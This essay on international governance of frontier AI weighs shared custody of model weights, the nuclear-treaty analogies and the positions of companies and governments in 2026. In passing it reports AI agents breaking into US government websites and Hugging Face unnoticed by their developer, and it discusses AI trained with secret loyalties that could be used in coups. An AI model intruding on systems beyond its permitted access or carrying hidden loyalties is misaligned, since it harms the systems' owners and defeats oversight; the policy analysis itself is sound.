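Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is more sceptical of combining Western AGI development. When several developers compete, each has the expertise to recognise wrongdoing by the others and an incentive to expose it. Competition also pushes them to sell good models soon and cheaply, and to convince customers that those models don't secretly favour the developer. A single project could keep its best system to itself without losing business to rivals.

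A single project would also work more closely with the US government, partly because a president has limited attention to divide among companies. Its designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies fine-tune the model and compete to sell access. But these safeguards would depend on policy, which is easier to reverse than competition. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks "once it has huge amounts of power".

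They concede that centralizing would probably reduce racing between Western companies. The effect on security is harder to predict, because a single project might be better protected but would attract more serious attacks. China might also speed up in response. Their best guess is that centralizing is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, though they are very uncertain.

In the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar explain how this could threaten a democracy. Someone seizing power has traditionally needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, many of the soldiers sent to parliament were reluctant to use force, and legislators voted to end martial law within hours. AI that could do those soldiers' and officials' work would remove this obstacle. The report identifies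 three dangers:

- AI systems that are openly loyal to the head of a government or company
- AI systems with secret loyalties that someone added during training
- a small group's exclusive access to capabilities useful in a coup, such as hacking or weapons design.

Shared custody would do better than a national project on all three. Partners could reject a constitution that made the AI loyal to one leader, an example MacAskill's draft gives of what its limits should prevent. They could also inspect the training for secret loyalties and refuse to unlock the model for a partner's coup. But a single project would have fewer independent experts looking for a secret loyalty than several competing companies would. If they all missed it, nobody outside the project would have an equally capable model to use in resisting.

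*AGI and World Government* identifies another difficulty with large coalitions. Other states might restrain a single leading country by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A consortium would be harder to restrain, because it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential opponents outside. Adding members therefore strengthens the checks within the group but weakens those from outside. MacAskill's argument seems persuasive about the risk of autocracy within one member, while Hadshar and Davidson's seems persuasive about the danger to everyone outside the consortium.

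Independent researchers could replace some of the scrutiny that rivals provide. In September 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agents had got into the websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI hadn't noticed the intrusions, and researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found them. A custody group could give such researchers access and let them publish without its permission. However, its members could withdraw that access more easily than they could abolish a rival.

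### The nuclear treaty and the excluded states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises only five of its members as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a weapon before 1967. India never joined, and after it tested new weapons in 1998, the Indian government adviser Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid".

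| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged group | Five states that tested a weapon before 1967 | Nine founders with keys |
| What others give up | Nuclear weapons | Training above 10^27 FLOP without permission |
| What they receive | Help with peaceful nuclear technology | Access to some models and a share of the profits |
| What the privileged states promise | To negotiate toward disarmament | To share newly valuable resources fairly and not violate sovereignty |
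| Entry to the privileged group | Closed | Closed, though others can buy a stake |

The nuclear bargain has lasted for more than half a century. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, though alliances and technical difficulty also helped. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Many states will evidently accept an unequal bargain for a long time, but they still expect the other side to keep its promises.

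A non-proliferation agreement for AI would require the states that accept its limits to give up more than the nuclear one does. Reactors and bombs are different machines, so a country can have nuclear electricity without nuclear weapons. But the same AI model can find a flaw in a power grid's software for a defender or an attacker. A state that accepts limits on dangerous models may therefore also lose access to some of the most useful ones.

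The nine founders have about 9% of the world's people, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest.

Görgen, a Brazilian policy specialist, makes a similar complaint about the American commitment of September 2026. The companies' executives and President Trump signed it at a White House lunch, and under it audit reports go to the companies' own boards rather than to a public authority. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also been meeting since July to design a private standards body. Görgen objects that these arrangements settle who has authority over the models before settling how to contain them, and that the rest of the world was absent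 when they were made. A treaty among nine rich countries would include more governments, but still exclude most of the world.

Security rules that seem neutral can have the same effect. Sastry and colleagues point out that policymakers may prefer to keep AI chips in states that are well equipped to prevent misuse. Those states also tend to be richer, so the rule would mostly deny chips to poorer ones. A handful of countries already host the vast majority of large cloud companies' AI data centers. Belfield would have the countries that control chip exports use that control to discourage unsafe development, but a cartel could also use it to protect its profits.

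### The open-weight coalition's objection

Some technology companies oppose concentration for commercial and technical reasons. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises a statement that 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, issued on 24 July. The statement argues that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology with a few providers. It acknowledges that published weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace, but says defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that, by Microsoft's count, the statement had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

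Shared custody can also have single points of failure. Several data centers and spare keyholders would protect the service against a fire or a missing official. But every site would run the same model, so a flaw in its reasoning or security could affect users everywhere at once. A political dispute between keyholders could also shut down every site.

Open models would also limit a cartel's power. If outsiders can download a model that is three months behind, the members can charge extra only for those three months. But open models would also let dangerous capabilities spread, and banning them to prevent this would remove the limit on the cartel. As a partial solution, Sastry and colleagues suggest that a joint project might publish a model's weights once stronger models exist and the risks appear low. This wouldn't help outsiders with urgent problems, but the members couldn't take the weights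 back once they were published.

The signatories have their own interests. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that the companies also warned against driving more users to Chinese systems. *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) argues that two seemingly contradictory industry letters point toward the same future. The criticism of the companies' motives is fair, but it doesn't refute the argument about single points of failure.

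### Reserved equity and open accession

The 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing would stop the members from keeping all the gains but would do little to stop them from restricting supply.

Suppose 100 outside countries would each pay $1 billion a year for access, and 50 of them would pay as much as $3 billion. Ignoring costs, the lower price earns $100 billion and the higher one $150 billion, so the members earn more by charging the higher price and shutting out half the countries. The reserved share of the profits rises from $10 billion to $15 billion, which gives each of 184 countries an average of $27 million more. A country that still buys access pays an extra $2 billion and gets back about 1% of that increase.

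Reserved equity would hardly affect speed or security, since its holders wouldn't need to see the weights. Reserving computing time would address the restriction more directly. Sastry and colleagues suggest setting aside a fraction of existing capacity for the Global South at subsidized prices. A custody group that did this with its model would have less capacity for its members and would have to check more users for misuse.

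Open accession addresses exclusion directly. The draft treaty lets other countries join by investing, but members could still reject an applicant that was willing to invest and follow the rules. New members would gain influence over votes, but they would get no part of the key and so would have no physical control of the model.

A stronger version would set fixed conditions, such as passing a security inspection, and give a key share to any country that met them. If 12 more countries qualified, the group would have 21 keyholders and a two-thirds quorum of 14. Thieves would need more shares, and the original nine could no longer unlock the model without help. However, decisions would be slower, and there would be a greater risk of inspectors carrying training methods home. New members could hold keys before they gained access to those methods.

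### Expiry dates

An expiry date is meant to stop a temporary advantage from becoming permanent. The draft treaty's deadline for replacing the interim terms depends partly on when AGI arrives, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether it has. Members who liked the existing terms would have a reason to appoint experts who are cautious about declaring that AGI has arrived.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had a deadline. After 25 years, its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a limited time. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons lost much of their leverage. Those states were in a weak bargaining position because they also wanted to keep the treaty. In return for the extension, they got regular reviews and a goal of completing a nuclear test ban by 1996. States finished negotiating the ban that year, but it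 still hasn't entered into force.

A custody agreement could address the risk of a cartel by letting members' privileges expire while the security stayed in place. On a set date, members would lose their priority for chips and their right to exclude outsiders from AI trade, unless a wider group voted to renew them. The model weights would remain encrypted under the existing quorum. The deadline wouldn't slow everyday decisions, but members might rush to use their advantages before it, and outsiders might start preparing large training runs in advance.

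### Rival consortia

A second consortium would restore some of the competition that Hadshar and Davidson want to preserve. Its experts could test the first group's claims, and countries excluded from the first could turn to the second. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states without a frontier developer pool their capability regionally as one part of their strategy. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

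Adding a second consortium would probably reduce safety more than the other remedies. Each consortium would fear falling behind, so neither could pause as easily as a monopoly could. Thieves would also have another set of weights to target. If each consortium had an independent 2% chance per year of losing its weights, the chance that at least one did in a given year would be about 4%. The two might also collude, as two companies in a concentrated market can.

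The consortia could reduce racing by inspecting each other's sites and accepting the same limits on training. That would take a second agreement between rivals, though they wouldn't have to share a model or their training methods. Having more than one consortium would also give excluded states a choice of supplier, which no reform within a single project can offer.

### Keyholders who are not states

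Sastry and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could share control over risky training runs. The same idea could apply to finished weights. The rule could require approval from two of three independent keyholders, perhaps a judge, a scientist and a representative of a medical charity, as well as from six of nine states. ICANN's keyholders, who are private individuals from many countries, already do a similar job.

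Requiring shares from two additional, independent keyholders would help if six governments colluded to use the model against someone else. Thieves would also need two more shares. But if each independent keyholder had a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that the members could not unlock the model would rise from 0.8% to about 3.6%. The members would also have to reach two more people in an emergency, and a hostile government might threaten or arrest the independent keyholders.

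Independent keyholders would be much less useful against a cartel that withholds the model, because a key can only block an action. The judge and the scientist couldn't make the members serve Nigerian hospitals. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a veto could "concentrate enormous power" in each party that has it, so the three keyholders would need fixed terms and public rules for removing them.

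### Citizens' assemblies

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), co-written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and governments. Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen to reflect a population, often partly by lottery, and give them time and expert advice to discuss an issue.

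The essay compares the AI race to a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only after losing faith in the others. In the same way, states and companies might slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same. That trust would require verification and a witness whom everyone believes. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators hired by the companies, using the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival government.

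An assembly could give similar assurance to countries outside a custody group. It could hear evidence from inspectors and publish its opinion on whether each restriction matched a real danger. If it had 100 members and reflected the world's population, about nine would come from the nine founding countries.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals on AI. Before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, organizers of the Global Assembly recruited 100 people from around the world by lottery and gave them interpreters. These projects show that citizens' assemblies can work, but neither could make governments obey. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others.

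*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that giving citizens' assemblies a role in governing AI requires examining where they work best. Assemblies take weeks or months, so they would handle emergencies poorly, though an assembly could agree in advance on what officials may do. Secrecy is also a problem, because a hundred people can't safely read the details of a new cyberattack. Inspectors could describe the danger without explaining how to carry out the attack, but the assembly would then have to trust them.

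An assembly would have more influence if its decisions changed what happened by default. For example, a restriction it rejected could lapse after 90 days unless six founders voted to keep it and published their reasons. The founders could still keep a dangerous capability restricted, but they would have to justify this publicly each time.

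## Why companies and governments would give up sole control

A custody group would have to exist before an outside assembly or a second consortium could restrain it. To create one, the US government and a few American companies would have to share what they now control alone, and they would give up the most. Their partners would be easier to persuade because they have less to lose, but they could also contribute less.

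### What the United States would gain and lose

MacAskill's plan offers the US government help with money, people and chips.

Sharing costs matters only if training becomes extremely expensive. Members would invest in proportion to their equity, except that countries in good standing would get their combined 10% free. If others bought all the remaining shares, the United States, with 52% of the equity, would pay 52/90 of the cost, or 58%. That would save the United States about $2.8 billion on the $6.6 billion training run that the bridge-power blueprint projects for 2028. In the Forethought note, MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which would raise the saving to about $420 billion. Both projections could be right only if costs rose about 150-fold in two years. Private investors can easily pay the lower figure. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns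 day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion, enough for four such runs.

MacAskill also argues that foreign researchers might not want to help build AGI if doing so would leave the United States wholly dominant. The best American researchers might also be more willing to join an international project and accept its security rules. This is speculative, but a secret national project would probably have to exclude many foreign researchers, as the June 2026 order did at Anthropic.

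Chips are probably the best inducement. The partners could give the United States priority access to the most advanced ones. They could also press ASML, the Dutch maker of essential chipmaking machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chips, to expand production. American companies already get most of the world's AI chips, so the offer is mainly useful for increasing the total supply and keeping chips from rivals.

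In return, the United States would give up 48% of the equity, host only half of the project's chips and need five partners to unlock the weights. MacAskill concedes that the project would be more bureaucratic than a national one, which could make it fall behind competitors, and that it might be harder to secure.

### A choice with invented numbers

In a simple model of the decision, success means very capable AI that is safe and arrives before a hostile state's, and it is worth 100. The United States succeeds with probability 0.6 alone and 0.8 in a joint project, but it gets only 52% of the value if the project is joint. In either case, the United States loses L if the effort fails.

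- Alone: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4L = 60 − 0.4L
- Together: 0.8 × 52 − 0.2L = 41.6 − 0.2L

Joining is better than going alone if 0.2L is more than 18.4, which means that L, the loss from failure, must be more than 92. If the loss is 50, going alone is worth 40 and joining is worth 31.6. If the loss is 200, going alone is worth −20 and joining is worth 1.6. A president should therefore join if they think failure would be about as bad as success would be good, and refuse if they think it would be only a setback.

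All these numbers are made up, and the threshold moves a lot when they change:

| Assumption changed | Joining is better if L exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| The joint project succeeds with probability 0.7 | 236 |
| The joint project succeeds with probability 0.9 | 44 |
| The United States alone succeeds with probability 0.75 | 668 |
| The United States alone succeeds with probability 0.5 | 28 |
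| The United States gets 60% of the value | 60 |
| The project costs 10, and the United States pays 58% of that if it joins | 71 |
| As above, but the joint project is three times larger | 129 |

The leader's confidence matters most. A country that thinks it will probably win anyway will share only if it fears failure enormously, and if the joint project were no likelier to succeed than a national one, no value of L would justify joining. Cost-sharing can also backfire, as the last two rows show, because MacAskill wants much larger training runs, and paying 58% of a project three times the size costs more than paying for all of the original.

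The model also combines two kinds of failure, an accident and a rival's victory. A joint project can reduce the risk of an accident by slowing down, but that gives a rival time to catch up. Someone who mainly fears China would therefore expect less from the project than someone who mainly fears losing control of AI, even if both put L at 200.

MacAskill similarly distinguishes two scenarios. In one, American leaders think AI will be about as important as electricity or the internet, so they care mostly about sharing costs. In the other, they think AI could soon improve itself extremely fast, and they would accept much larger sacrifices. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely in the second scenario, but he considers the first scenario more probable.

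### Whether the partners' threats are credible

The plan also relies on threats. If the United States refused to share, other countries could withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China, close their markets to American AI, ban their citizens from working on American projects, or build a competing AGI program. MacAskill even mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centers.

Withholding equipment is the strongest of these. ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Chipmakers already own many of these machines, so refusing to sell more would reduce supply slowly. Refusing to service the existing ones would work faster. South Korea might have more immediate leverage, because its companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. None of the eight other founders could withhold the leading AI chips, since Nvidia is American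 and Taiwan isn't a founder.

Some evidence suggests that supply threats can change US policy. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, and President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Within weeks, the two governments had suspended parts of their measures. But the Netherlands and South Korea, unlike China, depend on the United States for their defence. The Dutch company ASML also makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the US government could retaliate by blocking their export. A Dutch threat alone would not be very credible, so a joint threat by several suppliers would be better.

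The remaining threats are weaker:

- A country that closed its market to American AI would be doing to its own hospitals and companies what Washington did to them in June 2026. Excluding American suppliers from government contracts would cost less and so be easier to believe.
- Democracies rarely stop their citizens from working abroad, and researchers could emigrate.
- Airbus, the usual model for a joint European competitor, took about three decades to deliver more aircraft than Boeing.
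- Nobody would expect New Zealand or Canada to bomb an American data center.

MacAskill replies that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little under the plan. The model partly supports this. If there is a one-in-four chance that the partners would withhold equipment, and this would reduce the American chance of success from 0.6 to 0.5, the threshold for L falls from 92 to 71. But a threat this weak wouldn't change the mind of a president who puts L at 50.

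### What the partners and China would want

The eight other founders would share 15% of the equity, less than 2% each on average. They would also get a key share, data centers and access that no single government could cut off overnight. In exchange, they would stop training frontier models independently and commit their chip supplies. This would require almost nothing of New Zealand but more of Britain, where Google DeepMind is based.

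The partners might be able to get better terms. If L is 150 in the model, going alone is worth nothing to the United States, while joining has positive value at any share above 37.5%. The partners could therefore hold out for much more than 48% for themselves and the other members combined, but they would need to do so before promising their chips to the project.

Buying a stake would give China votes and the right to buy frontier chips. That right could be very valuable. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) notes that the United States had just moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. But China would get no part of the key, and it would need permission for large training runs from an organization in which the United States has most of the votes. If China refused these terms, the members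 would shut it out of AI-related trade.

A coalition without China could also make China more dangerous. If part of the rise from 0.6 to 0.8 comes from beating China more often, that part of the United States' gain comes at China's expense. This would give China a reason to race, steal the weights or attack the data centers before the project was far ahead.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States made a comparable offer in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations. Baruch kept the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of an international atomic energy authority, but added compulsory inspections and sanctions that no member of the Security Council could veto (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). The United States would start destroying its bombs only after the system was in place.

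Under these terms the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and it couldn't have blocked a punishment. It had good reason to expect to be outvoted. The UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then set up controls. The United States refused, because without inspections another country could build a bomb in secret. The Soviet Union was already trying to do so, using information its spies had taken from Los Alamos, and it tested its first bomb in August 1949.

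Even a fairer plan than Baruch's would probably have failed, because Stalin wanted a bomb and distrusted foreign inspectors. Still, better terms might have helped. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the original report, and quotes Robert Oppenheimer's view that Baruch's version was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Dean Acheson thought the veto clause added little, since only war could stop a great power that broke the treaty.

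Shared custody of AI has the same problem of who moves first. The partners would stop their own training and commit their chips, and the American developer would erase its readable copies of the model's weights. The partners couldn't verify the erasure, so in practice the developer would keep readable copies until the end, as the United States would have kept its atomic bombs under Baruch's plan. If the developer instead gave the partners readable weights at the start, it could never get them back.

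MacAskill's treaty would give the United States a veto over any enforcement against itself, which should make it easier for the US Senate to accept. For China, the treaty is a worse offer than the one Baruch made to the Soviet Union, because Baruch would have removed everyone's veto over sanctions.

Summerscales describes how satellites, seismic sensors and air sampling eventually let countries monitor nuclear activity from outside. A large data center's electricity use can also be seen from outside, but that doesn't reveal what the chips are computing.

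The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946. It inspected nuclear facilities and promoted peaceful uses of nuclear energy, but didn't own the world's uranium or enrichment plants. States accepted inspection in return for technology, though some, including India, received help for peaceful purposes and later built weapons.

### What companies would want in return

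Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors pay such prices largely because they expect these companies to sell future models on their own terms.

Suppose shared custody reduced a $2 trillion company's value by a quarter. Its investors would lose $500 billion, 76 times the projected cost of the leading training run in 2028. A contractor that earned a 10% profit would need $5 trillion of government work to make that up. Paying for larger training runs would therefore not be enough. Governments could offer several other kinds of compensation:

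- They could let the company keep selling the shared model and pay the members a royalty.
- They could give it equity in the joint project. MacAskill would let companies worth more than $1 trillion join, without votes.
- They could buy the model outright. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, but a court would have trouble valuing weights that might be obsolete in a year.

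Governments can also provide things that companies can't easily buy. MacAskill suggests they could order chips years in advance, commission power plants and waive planning rules. A company that has funding but no grid connection might find this help very attractive.

If one company got the whole contract and the members banned other frontier training, its competitors would lose their main business. Three equally placed companies would each face a two-thirds chance of losing out before the winner was chosen. They would probably lobby against the plan unless they could all take part.

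Some directors have more freedom than others to accept such a deal. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. But they would still need investors' money for the next model. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he worried that public investors would make those decisions harder. If they would, custody might be easier to negotiate before the companies go public.

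Protection from lawsuits could also persuade companies to give up sole control. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that OpenAI faces a class action after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In 1957 Congress capped liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million, with the government covering up to $500 million of it, because companies were reluctant to build reactors without a limit. A similar cap for models in shared custody could save companies a lot of money. It would also make them less careful, and Duball quotes a Harvard researcher who thinks AI's risks can't be reduced without "robust legal liability."

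Companies already lack sole control of their models. The US government restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the White House declined to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". A treaty with published procedures might be more predictable, but the companies would have to satisfy eight more governments, and Washington would keep its existing legal powers over them.

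### Where companies stood in late 2026

Many people inside the companies want a way to slow down together. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

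Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, though both would prefer that they both stop. Shared custody could help because a member would need its partners' consent to race ahead with the shared model. But the employees asked for tools to control the pace of development, not for shared custody, and a company could accept limits on its pace while keeping its weights to itself.

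The companies' leaders also want more oversight. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all proposed independent testing before release and a single American-led body that could restrict access to dangerous models. Amodei would let a federal agency block a model's public release, but the company would still hold the weights and could use them internally.

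*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September and called for coordination, first among democracies and then with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. But Amodei presents coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI", while shared custody would require giving up some of both.

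Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown can protect the leader's position. Giving up sole control of the best model would be a much better test of a company's sincerity, because the leader would lose the most.

### Antitrust law

The calls for a slowdown led to a lawsuit within a week. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers sued on 18 September on behalf of people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They argue that the companies' leaders publicly agreed to compete less, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while Altman had said the companies didn't need to wait for one.

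A private custody agreement would be easier to challenge in court than these public statements of support, because three competitors that needed each other's consent to release a model would be directly limiting what they sell. The statements are weaker evidence of a deal, and the court had not ruled on whether a deal existed.

An agreement that governments require by law would be much safer. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for regulation. Informal encouragement isn't enough, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' tacit approval did not protect oil companies that had fixed prices. But American law allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against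 antitrust claims. The emergency agency FEMA used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". The worry is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss safety in private could also discuss prices. For shared custody, Congress could limit the exemption to decisions about the keys and require the companies to keep records of every meeting.

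### Washington's position

The Trump administration has chosen self-regulation, in the form of the Joint Commitment mentioned earlier. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the six companies that signed it on 29 September as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes its four layers:

1. internal controls on what models can do, including safeguards against hacking other systems
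2. an internal team to check those controls
3. an outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of each company's board, which receives the reports.

Trump called this voluntary accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump also suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry but, according to Görgen, did not specify its members, timetable or powers.

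Trump was more explicit about international control at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's headline has "robust regulations". Opposition to robust regulation might still allow a loose agreement among allies, but "globalist regulation" clearly covers a treaty that gives eight foreign governments power over an American model.

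Trump also called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need careful management. In the model, this view corresponds to a low value of L, which is consistent with refusing to share control.

At the same summit, President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The country that is behind in AI gives up little by calling for cooperation, and Xi's call included no reported offer to share control of a Chinese model.

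Congress seems unlikely to act soon either. Duball describes it as at an impasse over AI legislation, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic for Amodei's November proposals. There is some public pressure. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new campaign, Team Human, whose central demand is an international agreement to slow AI development. The 21 governments' call in September concerned supervision, and none of these groups has asked a company to let anyone else hold part of the key.

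### First steps that need little trust

Governments that won't share their best model might still share something less valuable. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small start to cooperation between the two countries. The hotline would give neither country control over the other's models, but each could learn whether the other reports incidents honestly.

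**Escrow of a retired model.** Businesses often ask a software supplier to leave its source code with an independent agent, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI company could do something similar with an old model:

1. The company chooses a model that open-weight models have overtaken and that tests show would add little danger if it leaked. With a lag of three to seven months, many year-old models should meet the first condition.
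2. It encrypts a copy and splits the key among five governments, any three of which can open it.
3. The agreement lists the conditions for release, such as the company's collapse or a cutoff of foreign users that lasts more than 30 days.
4. Once a year, the keyholders unlock the model, run a fixed set of questions and lock it again.

Anthropic would lose very little. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so it has to store them anyway. It could also keep its own copy, because the purpose is to guarantee access rather than to restrain the company, so nobody would need to prove that no other copy exists. If there were another shutdown like the one in June 2026, foreign hospitals could use an older model, provided they had arranged for the chips to run it.

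Even this would need Washington's cooperation, because American officials might treat handing over the encrypted weights and key shares as an export. The keyholders would also be practising with a model that nobody has much reason to steal, so they could learn whether their equipment works and whether officials turn up, but not whether a government would keep its word about a frontier model.

**A joint veto over one use.** The next step could be shared control over one dangerous use of a current model. Suppose a company makes a version of its model for vaccine research, with some biological safeguards removed. It would encrypt that version, and three of five governments would have to approve each project before anyone could decrypt it. The company would keep sole control of the ordinary model.

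The company could easily evade this veto by making another unlocked version, so outside evaluators working inside the company would have to watch for that. But the governments would be making real decisions about an important capability, and everyone could see how long they took and whether any demanded favours in return for approval.

That record could affect whether the United States ever agrees to share more. In the model, the threshold for L falls from 236 to 92 if the United States raises its estimate of the joint project's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.8. Two years of prompt decisions on vaccine projects might persuade a sceptical government to raise its estimate. If the five governments can't agree on those projects, the United States would have good reason to lower its estimate.
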